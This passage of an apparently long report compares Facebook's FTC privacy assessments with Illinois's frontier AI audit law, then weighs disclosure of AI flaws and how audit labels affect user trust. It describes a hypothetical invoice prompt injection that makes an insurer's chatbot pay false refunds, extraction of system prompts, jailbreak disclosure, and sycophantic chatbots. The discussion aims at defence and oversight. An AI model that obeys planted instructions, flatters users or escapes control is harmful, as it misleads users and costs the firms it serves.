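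According to EPIC, the 2015 and 2017 assessments both record that one of Facebook's controls required certain app developers to agree to its policies. That control could work every time without preventing a developer from agreeing and then selling the data. Facebook also had a contractual right to audit developers. Gray cites a former employee who described trying, without success, to persuade senior executives to use it in 2011 and 2012.

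PwC could have found part of the problem without help from Facebook's managers. In 2014 an auditor could have set up two test accounts that were friends, installed an app on one, and checked what the app received about the other. Gray found no sign in the redacted reports that either company had mapped where users' information went, which is usually a central step in a privacy audit. Such a map would have shown friends' data leaving Facebook without their consent.

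The sale was much harder to detect because it happened outside Facebook's systems. But Facebook's staff knew about it after late 2015, and an auditor who asked them for a list of known misuse by developers could have learned of it. EPIC argues that proper assessments would have warned the FTC long before 2018. That argument is convincing for the apps' access to friends' data, but for the sale it depends on Facebook answering the auditor honestly.

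The FTC did notice one weakness in June 2015, when it complained that PwC had excluded companies that Facebook had bought but still ran independently, and that the report didn't show how Facebook had dealt with the effect of its acquisitions on privacy. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", for Facebook to forward to the FTC. It said that it had tested Facebook's controls wherever those companies used them. The FTC raised the same concern in 2017 and received similar letters. According to EPIC, it did not inquire further. EPIC was not neutral, since it had brought the original complaints against Facebook and was suing the FTC, but the letters support its account of what the FTC asked.

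Gray's paper is a draft based on public documents, and the blacked-out passages in those documents may contain tests that Gray couldn't see. Still, the redactions don't change PwC's conclusion.

More frequent assessments would probably not have helped. PwC's three reports were all favourable, and assessments every six months with the same criteria would most likely have produced nine favourable reports.

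### The stricter order of 2020

The settlement announced in July 2019 took effect after a judge approved it in April 2020. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) keeps the two-yearly interval but changes almost everything else about the assessments.

The order addresses the circular evidence by requiring that no finding "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by Facebook's management. The assessor must list the documents, samples and interviews behind each conclusion and explain why they are sufficient. The assessor must also identify gaps and weaknesses, and measure the programme against the order's requirements instead of a list that Facebook wrote. The order also requires Facebook to monitor outside developers through manual reviews, automated scans and tests at least once a year.

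Facebook must also disclose all material facts to the assessor. If it confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days, then send updates every 30 days until it has dealt with the problem. If this rule had applied when Facebook learned of the sale in late 2015, PwC and the FTC should have known by early 2016, two years before the public did.

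Facebook still picks the assessor, but an FTC official and a committee of independent board members must approve the choice. Facebook can't dismiss the assessor without the committee's agreement. The committee meets the assessor every quarter, partly without managers present. The assessor can't withhold documents from the FTC by calling them confidential. The order also extends the assessments to WhatsApp. According to the FTC's fact sheet, Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance and could face civil or criminal penalties.

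The consulting firm Protiviti did the first assessment under the new rules, covering the six months to April 2021. Swift (2021) reported that the firm found significant "gaps and weaknesses", although it considered the new programme appropriately comprehensive. Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the FTC agreement had improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy.

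PwC's three earlier reports were favourable, so this result suggests that the new rules made the assessment more demanding. But it is only one result, and a different firm did the work. The programme was also new, so even a lenient assessor might have found gaps.

Outsiders can't judge how serious the gaps were. The order requires Facebook to send assessments to the FTC but not to publish them. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the copy released to the news service had the full explanation of the weaknesses blacked out. Even the number of people working on privacy is missing from Facebook's cover letter. Readers can learn only that the government-required assessment found weaknesses, whereas the WhatsApp audits, which Meta commissioned voluntarily, let them see which 15 weaknesses remained open.

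### Who the Illinois act covers

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, calls it the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Together with their affiliates, they must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold doesn't measure a model's ability, so a company that trained an equally capable model with fewer operations could fall outside the act.

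The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later.

### What the yearly audit checks

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is the developer's own written plan for managing catastrophic risks. The developer must publish it, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does in response, how it handles safety incidents and how it manages risks from models used only inside the company.

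The same section requires developers to publish a report with each new or substantially changed model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The auditor would check these duties too, but would probably spend most of the audit on the framework.

The act limits catastrophic risk to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition leaves out most problems an ordinary security audit looks for.

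| Problem | Does the act require the audit to cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon | Yes | The framework must address this risk |
| A thief copies an unreleased model | Yes | The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased models |
| A thief copies a model already on sale | Not clearly | The topic on protecting models mentions only unreleased ones |
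| A flaw exposes millions of users' conversations | No | A loss of privacy isn't a catastrophic risk |
| A planted instruction makes the insurer's chatbot pay a false refund | No | The insurer doesn't train frontier models, and the loss is far too small |

A developer could promise more in its framework than the act demands. If it promised to protect users' conversations, the auditor would have to check that promise too, because the developer must comply with its whole framework. This gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

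### Who may audit, and what they must report

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but the act doesn't name any, and none are settled yet for judging whether a model could escape human control.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the results. New York's financial cybersecurity rule is looser because it lets the largest firms use their own internal auditors. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, would count.

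The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the act requires it to publish. But it can impose security rules, such as restricting note-taking and copying or requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improving compliance
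- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether it has given named senior staff the power to carry out its duties
- the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages these
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions" on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

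### Whether the act repairs the weaknesses of the Facebook assessments

The act only partly limits the company's control over the criteria. The state chose the ten required topics, which are better than Google's seven vague points. But the developer still sets the thresholds and decides what to do when a model crosses one. Suppose its framework requires extra protection only when a model can design a new pandemic virus without help. An auditor could find full compliance even if experts thought that threshold far too high. The act requires recommendations on how to comply better, but not an assessment of whether the framework itself is good enough.

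The act's rules on evidence are weaker than those in the FTC's 2020 order. Auditors get access to documents and must describe their methods, which should reveal if a report is based only on interviews. But the act doesn't stop them from relying mainly on managers' statements, and they don't have to explain why their evidence is sufficient. They also don't have to state an AI Assurance Level, which would show readers how far the auditor had trusted the company.

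An auditor could also miss an incident that the developer knew about, as PwC may have done. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or sooner to an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger, but they have no duty to tell the auditor. The act counts a stolen model as an incident only when death or injury results. If an employee stole an unreleased model in March 2028 and nobody was hurt, the theft alone wouldn't count. The auditor should be able to find the theft by asking for the right records. A false answer might break the act's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it is less clear that silence would.

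Employees who work on serious safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state, and the developer can't retaliate. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. Gray had urged the FTC to support people who report violations, since companies have little reason to reveal misuse that nobody else is likely to discover. The Illinois protections could help, although these reports don't automatically reach the auditor either.

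The Illinois act's rules on independence are stricter than those Facebook faced in 2012, but the developer still chooses the auditor without needing approval from the state or an independent board committee. It can also replace an auditor after a critical report. The act bans linking payment to the results, but the auditor can still hope to be rehired the next year.

The clearest improvement is that the Illinois act requires developers to publish their reports, whereas EPIC had to request PwC's and then sue for more of them. Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify their redactions as far as those concerns allow, so a reader could at least learn that a missing page concerned, for example, the defences around an unreleased model.

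Illinois, however, may see less than the FTC does. The FTC receives Facebook's full assessments and can demand the assessor's documents. The Illinois act entitles officials only to the redacted report, and an auditor who couldn't keep notes would have little to show them. The attorney general might obtain the full version in an investigation, since developers must keep it for as long as they offer a frontier model, plus five years. But until officials had it, they would struggle to tell whether a redaction was justified.

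The Illinois act requires yearly audits, twice as often as Facebook's assessments, but it sets no deadline for finishing an audit and doesn't say what period one must cover. Facebook's assessor has to finish within 60 days after the reporting period ends. An Illinois auditor hired in January 2028 could deliver the audit report in December, and the developer could then take another 30 days to publish it. By then, the report might describe models that few people still used. The developer must publish its own report for each new model, but the act doesn't require a new audit.

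The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer might prefer paying the penalty to publishing a damaging audit, although skipping the audit would also attract attention.

### California and New York

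Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that neither of those laws requires yearly independent audits. California added laws on independent verifiers in September 2026, so Davis Wright Tremaine's July comparison is no longer complete for that state.

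A developer that operates in all three states could use one framework for most of its duties, and the Illinois audit would then check a document that residents of the other two states can also read. Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. If Illinois designates a federal standard with audit requirements at least as strict, a developer can declare that it will follow that standard instead.

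The Illinois act would not require the New York insurer to commission an audit. The insurer's legal duty to test the chatbot comes mainly from New York's financial cybersecurity rule, which doesn't specifically require anyone to try the invoice trick.

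## Whether publishing findings helps attackers or makes firms fix flaws

The Illinois act lets developers redact whatever they must to protect cybersecurity. The worry behind that exception is that a published finding tells attackers where to strike. Suppose the insurer publishes its January audit in February, including the invoice trick. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. The report reveals a weakness that attackers didn't know about.
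2. Some attackers will read the report and learn enough from it to attack.
3. When they do, some systems will still have the weakness.
4. The harm from those attacks will outweigh the benefits of publishing.

Any of these can be false. A dishonest garage may have discovered the invoice trick already, and the auditor can report that planted text triggered refunds but leave out the text itself. Whether vulnerable systems remain depends on who runs the software. The insurer runs the only copy of its chatbot, so one fix protects every customer. A company whose customers install its software themselves has to wait for each of them to update, and people who have downloaded a model may never replace it. The argument against publishing is therefore strongest for detailed reports of unfixed flaws in software that many people run themselves.

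### The case against relying on secrecy

Computer security specialists have argued for decades that secrecy protects systems poorly. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy stole the whole system. They accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to depending on it. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a company that trusts in secrecy may feel safer than it is. Secrecy also keeps other developers from learning which mistakes to avoid.

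One of their examples concerns personal data. By the 2000s, companies and governments were publishing "anonymised" records, such as people's Netflix viewing histories, even though some experts doubted that the method worked. General warnings failed to change this, and organisations became more careful only after researchers showed publicly that they could identify people in the data. By then, nobody could take back the records already released.

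Publishing findings helps only if people act on them, though. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. Similarly, a published audit puts no pressure on a firm to fix flaws if nobody reads it.

Much of this applies to AI. If the insurer's chatbot is safe only while its system prompt is secret, the insurer is making the mistake Kerckhoffs described, because a customer may get the model to reveal the prompt. But AI models differ from ciphers in some ways. Someone who loses the key to a good cipher can replace it in minutes, whereas a developer can't simply replace a model's tendency to follow instructions in an invoice. Publishing a model's training data could also expose private records, though researchers may need that data to understand the model's flaws.

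Tests are another exception. If the auditor published all 30 of the invoices and other documents used in January, the AI developer could train the model to resist those 30, and the July results would overstate the chatbot's security. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in computer security for a system that becomes less useful just because its full details are public.

None of this supports announcing a flaw on the day someone finds it. According to Hall and colleagues, most security researchers favour telling the developer first and the public later. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when to publish and how much detail to include, and researchers can study both.

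### Three studies of disclosure

None of the following studies concerns AI systems, but they do measure how attackers, companies and bug hunters responded to published information about security.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure, in which the discoverer of a software flaw tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the discoverer first tells the software's maker or a security company. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which flag suspicious traffic, at 960 firms, according to their summary for LSE Business Review. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, and the researchers matched them with records in the US National Vulnerability Database, according to Bhattacharya's course summary of the same title.

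Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised the risk that a firm would suffer its first attack on any given day. These effects were larger when many other flaws became public at the same time, possibly because attackers prefer moments when security staff are overstretched. The total number of attacks was about the same under both methods, but after full disclosure they started and ended sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that publicity made firms install protections faster, so attackers gave up earlier.

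That inference is plausible, but equal numbers of attacks don't mean equal harm. An alert records suspicious activity, not a loss, and an attack is more likely to succeed before a patch exists. The researchers also couldn't choose at random which flaws were fully disclosed, so the two groups may have differed in ways the database doesn't record. Most importantly, both groups of flaws eventually became public, so the study supports giving the software's maker a head start but not keeping findings secret permanently.

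*Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness* (Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment on whether publicity makes firms improve, covering 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. The researchers rated each firm by how much spam its computers sent and how many phishing websites it hosted, both possible signs that criminals have taken over its machines. In July, September and November 2017, they emailed the 631 firms in the treatment group their figures and their rank among similar firms, and sent the control group nothing. The ratings also appeared on a public website.

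The researchers compared the 565 firms that the emails reached with 565 matched controls. On one of two lists that track spam, the emailed firms' spam volume fell by about 13% relative to the controls, though the 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to 24%. The other list showed no change. Among firms that had sent spam before the experiment, the drop on the first list was about 35%. The researchers found no overall effect on phishing websites. They suggest that web-hosting companies have little reason to remove a paying customer whose site harms only outsiders.

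The third email had no clear effect. Zhuang and colleagues think firms had stopped paying attention. If they are right, a report every six months may not keep a company attentive to its flaws. However, the estimates for the three emails are imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance.

Every treated firm received both a private warning and a public rating, so the experiment can't show which one worked. The researchers acknowledge that the emails may have reached only operating staff, and that few customers or investors may have known about the ratings. If so, most of the improvement came from telling firms about a problem they hadn't noticed, which a confidential audit also does.

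Even a report about a fixed flaw might help attackers by showing them where to look next. Ahmed, Lee and Deokar tested a version of this idea in *Does Public Disclosure of Vulnerabilities Affect Hacker Participation in Bug Bounty Programs?*, using data from a large bug bounty platform. Over 80 months, 368 firms resolved 83,473 reports and published 8,712 of them, or 10.4%. The researchers checked whether the share of past reports a firm had published predicted how many new ones it resolved each month.

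Firms that published a larger share of their reports later resolved fewer new ones, and fewer hackers succeeded in finding flaws. Only reports of genuine flaws had this effect, and only on experienced hackers. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to fixation, the tendency to get stuck on familiar examples, but they didn't observe the hackers' thinking. Another explanation is that a firm might start publishing more once it has fixed most of its easy bugs, when new discoveries would fall anyway.

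The result is mildly reassuring about publishing fixed flaws, but bounty hunters earn money only for new flaws, while a criminal can use an old one against anybody who hasn't installed the patch. If the effect is real, it also has a drawback for the insurer, because hackers who report flaws for a reward would find fewer of them too.

### Coordinated disclosure and shorter deadlines

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise between immediate publication and secrecy. The person who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows a limited time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. Without a deadline, the developer could postpone publication forever and would have less reason to hurry.

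For years, 90 days was a common limit on the time between reporting a flaw and publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's limit for flaws it finds in other people's software. For flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027, the limit falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others. The limit remains seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will normally withhold full technical details until 30 days after a patch is available, so that users have time to install it.

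Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. AI can help developers write fixes faster, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The second reason weakens the first premise of the argument against publication. If an attacker had a 10% chance each month of discovering a flaw independently, the chance would be 10% over a 30-day wait and 27% over 90 days. But a shorter limit helps only if the developer can meet it. When a fix takes 60 days, publishing after 30 leaves users exposed for a month, so Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for systems that are hard to update.

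Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, show why companies keep flaws secret and why secrecy may not work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security company Calif found a critical flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another company, Wiz, independently discovered both flaws. Secrecy therefore couldn't guarantee that nobody else knew about them. The companies still tried to keep the flaws private from August until patches were ready in October, because AI models can quickly turn news of a flaw into a working attack. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that this process broke down when the patches were released. Companies rushed to install them, and many websites had gone offline as a precaution.

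### When the flaw is in a model's behaviour

Coordinated disclosure depends on the developer being able to fix the flaw and the discoverer knowing which developer to tell. Neither is certain when the flaw is a model's tendency to follow instructions planted in text it reads or to answer dangerous questions.

A fix for such a flaw is often only partial and can make the model perform worse, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted in earlier work on machine learning. This makes it hard to apply a rule of publishing only after a flaw is fixed. Brave, for example, published its attack on Comet and only then learned that the fix was still incomplete.

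The same attack may work on many companies' models. In April 2025 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, listed two jailbreaks that affected various AI services. Researchers who find a flaw like this often tell only one developer, or nobody, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). If that developer then publishes its fix, attackers could learn of a weakness that its competitors don't know about.

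*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that recipients rarely pass reports on. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more. Their free tool, FLARE-AI, turns one report into a standard file for every affected developer. When it launched in July, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and arrange disclosure with the affected companies where they think it justified, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

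Developers' own rules can prevent publication altogether. As of August 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic and OpenAI paid for jailbreaks related to weapons, but participants had to sign agreements to keep their findings confidential even after a fix. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks requires no such agreement. Researchers can warn other developers, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave look for jailbreaks themselves, so they stand to benefit from looser rules. But once a fix works, a permanent ban on publication is hard to defend on security grounds and mainly spares the developer embarrassment.

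Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, the non-profit AI evaluator Transluce tells the developer first about a security vulnerability that has a feasible fix, and generally publishes within 60 days. It may also warn other developers whose systems could share the flaw. It treats the most serious jailbreaks the same way. For most behavioural flaws, such as a model that manipulates its users, it decides case by case whether to notify the developer before publishing. If no fix is likely soon and attackers would gain little from publication, waiting only delays a warning that could help people choose a safer product.

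The invoice trick belongs partly in each group. The insurer can change its payment code to require an employee's approval for every refund, and can then safely publish that fix. But the wording that fooled the model might work on another company's chatbot built on the same model, so the insurer should send it to the AI developer and publish only a description.

### What to publish, and when

Hall and colleagues note that companies often commit to publishing an outside audit before it begins. The insurer should do the same, since it will be tempted to reconsider if the results are bad. The commitments suggested in the table are a judgement based on the evidence above, as none of the three studies tested a publication policy for AI.

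| Material | When to publish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's name, the scope, the dates and the versions tested | At once | Customers can see what nobody checked, and attackers learn little |
| A warning about a flaw that attackers are already using, with steps users can take | At once | Some attackers already know, but users may not |
| Technical details of an ordinary software flaw | After the fix, with about 30 extra days if customers must install it themselves | Other developers can avoid the mistake, and fewer vulnerable copies remain |
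| Flaws still open at the deadline | In summary, with the company's reasons and a date for the next update | Customers can judge the risk and press for a fix without attackers getting instructions |
| Prompt injections and jailbreaks that the developer can only make rarer | In summary, with the type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate | The exact wording might still work on this model or similar ones |
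| Attack texts that the auditor plans to reuse | Never while they are in use | The developer could train the model to pass the test |
| Passwords, customers' data and any weapon-making instructions the model produced | Never | Readers don't need them to judge the audit, and nobody can take them back |

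## What published audits do to users' trust

Most of the insurer's customers will probably see only a badge or a sentence on its website, however carefully the company writes up its January audit. Researchers can measure the effect on those customers in three ways. They can ask people how much they trust the system (stated trust). They can observe what people do, such as uploading a medical bill or choosing one company over another (behaviour). They can also check whether people's trust matches how secure the system really is (warranted trust).

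Users' trust in a system and the system's security can move in different directions. Suppose two insurers offer chatbots that look alike, but one insurer keeps customers' files in a storage folder that anyone on the internet can open. The table gives invented figures for the share of customers who would upload a medical bill.

| What customers see | Secure chatbot | Insecure chatbot | Average | Gap |
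|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| The same seal on both | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 points |
| A summary of each audit | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30 points |

The seal raises uploads by 15 percentage points and would probably raise the trust people report in a survey too. But it doesn't help customers tell the chatbots apart, and 15 more in every 100 users of the insecure one put a medical bill in the open folder. A label fails if it raises trust in an insecure product, even if the label is popular. The audit summaries lower average use slightly but protect customers better because they steer people away from the insecure chatbot.

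Most experiments on labels measure only the average, and usually only what people say.

### Labels that raised stated trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested a real Swiss label on imaginary AI systems. To earn the label, a company has outside auditors check its product against 35 criteria, 12 of them on security, and must fix any problems they find. The label lasts three years and requires two audits in that time, far fewer than a twice-yearly schedule would.

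The researchers surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each chose one low-stakes scenario, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes scenario, such as a medical diagnosis or a loan decision. They rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100, read about the label, then rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose by 9.1 points for high stakes, from 49.4 to 58.5, and by 6.6 points for low stakes, from 66.7 to 73.3. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 points for high stakes and 4.6 points for low stakes. Even with the label, people trusted the high-stakes systems less than they had trusted the low-stakes ones without it.

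All participants saw the label between their two ratings, so the study had no comparison group. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected and raised their scores to match. The systems were also hypothetical, so the study could not test whether participants' trust was justified.

The researchers also interviewed 12 people, who raised doubts that don't show up in the averages. Some worried that a label could lead to "blind trust" if it didn't state how accurate the AI was. They wanted to know who the auditors were and whether they had financial ties to the company. Eleven of the 12 thought the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same about the criteria for "fair user interaction". A security audit may therefore be easier to summarise for the public than a fairness audit. In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about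 AI.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to screen applicants. Some participants saw a certification label and others didn't. The label raised trust and the intention to use the system in all three experiments, which had 128, 232 and 846 participants.

On a seven-point scale, the most detailed label raised confidence in the system's competence by 2.6 points in the second experiment but only about 0.8 in the third. The earlier participants came from social media and were mostly young people living in Germany, while the third experiment used a sample chosen to resemble the UK population, so its result is probably a better guide to the insurer's customers.

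The second experiment also compared a plain label with one that listed seven EU guidelines for trustworthy AI. The longer label raised trust more, although it contained no results for MyJob and would have looked the same on any certified product. The insurer could therefore gain trust by adding general principles to its badge, without giving customers any evidence about its chatbot.

In the third experiment, labels on some products reduced trust in others. Participants who also rated a labelled system gave an unlabelled one 3.9 out of 7 for competence, while those who saw no labels gave it 4.2. The first group's intention to use it was also lower. If a competitor published an audit, the insurer could lose customers even if its chatbot were as secure as before. That puts pressure on every company to get some kind of label, including companies that couldn't pass a demanding audit.

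None of the participants used a certified system or gave one their data. They read only that experts had approved the product, not what flaws the experts had found, which had been fixed or which remained. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a badge can raise stated trust, but much weaker evidence of how a published security audit affects it.

### Certificates that made no measurable difference

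Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, came closer to measuring behaviour. They asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it to let a financial adviser invest. They randomly assigned each participant one of four advisers. Three were AI systems: one with no information about quality checks, one certified by the German testing organisation TÜV, and one with a mathematical proof that its computed results were correct. The fourth was a certified human.

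| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality information | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust in the three AI advisers did not differ significantly, and neither did the amount of money people gave them. The trust result is fairly informative because the averages and their spread imply that certification changed trust by somewhere between a fall of 0.3 points and a rise of 0.1. The rise in the Swiss survey's high-stakes scenarios, adjusted for the shorter scale, would have been almost 0.4 points.

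The investment figures are less certain because individual answers ranged from nothing to the full €100,000. By the same kind of calculation, the mathematical proof could have changed the average investment by anywhere from a decrease of about €3,000 to an increase of about €12,000. Tausch and colleagues suggest that a certificate might affect what people do without affecting what they say. That is possible, but the data don't establish it, and participants risked no real money.

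The results likely differ in part because participants read different descriptions of the certification. Tausch and colleagues told people that the TÜV certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. de Almeida and colleagues gave no such warning and said that a panel of experts had verified the product against criteria for trustworthy AI. An honest audit report states its limits, as both WhatsApp reports did, so the experiment by Tausch and colleagues, which found no effect, may better reflect how a careful reader would respond to an audit.

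The certificates did make people feel they understood the verified adviser better than the one with no quality information, even though few could have checked a mathematical proof. If an audit summary has the same effect, some customers may feel well informed about a chatbot they still can't assess.

Earlier research on labels is mixed too. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Kim and colleagues that found no effect of labels on trust in online shops, and a 2016 study that did find one. A 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues found that AI certification labels had no effect on trust, although people considered a seal for mathematical proof more important than seals for transparency or training data. People can want a certificate and still not change their opinion when they see one. Wischnewski also worked on the robo-adviser experiment, so the two null results for AI come from overlapping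 teams.

Adam and colleagues offer a partial explanation, the trust tipping point. A seal can help a website that seems somewhat untrustworthy, but it adds nothing once a site seems trustworthy enough. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, describe the theory slightly differently, with labels working best on moderately trustworthy systems and less well at both extremes. Either way, a well-known company might gain little from a badge that would help an unknown one. An unknown insurer would then have more reason to buy a badge, however good or bad its security is.

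Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels that graded a model's accuracy and energy use. How much they trusted a label depended heavily on whether they believed the organisation behind it. One participant described the label as "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

People can also believe a label but misunderstand what it covers. In a 1999 study that Tausch and colleagues review, Houston and Taylor found that a seal covering an online shop's business and security practices raised people's expectations of its products. The insurer's customers could similarly take a security audit as a sign that the chatbot gives correct answers about their policies.

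### When the news is bad

In the second part of the robo-adviser experiment, set five imaginary years later, half of the participants learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year, and half that it had lost 3% a year. These returns affected ratings far more than any certificate did. On a seven-point scale, people rated the successful advisers 4.9 for dependability and the unsuccessful ones 3.4, although the text named market conditions as one of the causes.

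Visible results are an even worse guide to security than to investment skill. A chatbot that leaves its stored files open to the public can answer questions as well as a secure one, so satisfied customers may trust it for years until someone misuses the files.

Tausch and colleagues had expected a certified adviser to lose more trust after a failure than an uncertified one, because people would feel misled by the certificate. They found no clear sign of this. But a bad investment doesn't show that the certifier made a mistake, whereas a leak through a folder that an auditor had called secure would show that the auditor did.

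A published audit often lists a system's weaknesses. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to a warning about an AI's behaviour in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Each of the 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a longer version that mentioned harm to relationships.

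Both warnings lowered trust slightly. The largest effect was 0.18 standard deviations, meaning about 57% of the people who saw the warning trusted the chatbot less than the average person who didn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. People were also a little less likely to say they would use it again. But the warnings made no reliable difference to whether people thought they were in the right or were willing to apologise, though the experiment can't rule out a small effect on either.

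If security warnings work the same way, a user might read that an AI browser can follow instructions planted in web pages, trust it a bit less, and still connect it to their email. The comparison is loose because the flattery warning didn't mention an auditor, a fix or a date, and flattery may be unusually hard to resist. A person can act on a security warning with one decision, such as not connecting an account.

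A third group in the experiment saw only a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. The banner had no detectable effect. Neither this result nor other experiments on whether people trust a text or a decision less when they learn that AI produced it are evidence about audits, because such notices give no information about quality.

Telang and Wattal found that software companies' share prices fell by about 0.6% after announcements of vulnerabilities in their products. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $60 million, which could make managers nervous about publishing an audit. But investors were estimating future profits, and their reaction doesn't show how many customers left or whether those who stayed were safe. An announcement of a new flaw is also different from an audit that reports flaws the company has already fixed.

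### Whether information helps people choose well

An experiment on warranted trust has to include good and bad products and test whether people can tell them apart. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on the accuracy of AI systems. In each of ten rounds, participants were given a task, such as spotting a fake hotel review, and could do it themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Some of the systems were "lemons", an economist's term for bad products that buyers can't distinguish from good ones.

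Each system had one score for accuracy and another for the quality of its data. Some participants saw neither score, some saw only the accuracy score, and another group, which faced many low-quality systems, saw both.

Participants with no information about the systems used AI too little when low-quality systems ("lemons") were rare and too much when they were common. Showing participants the accuracy score didn't change how often they used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it was smaller when most systems were lemons. A survey that asked only about willingness to use AI could have missed this benefit.

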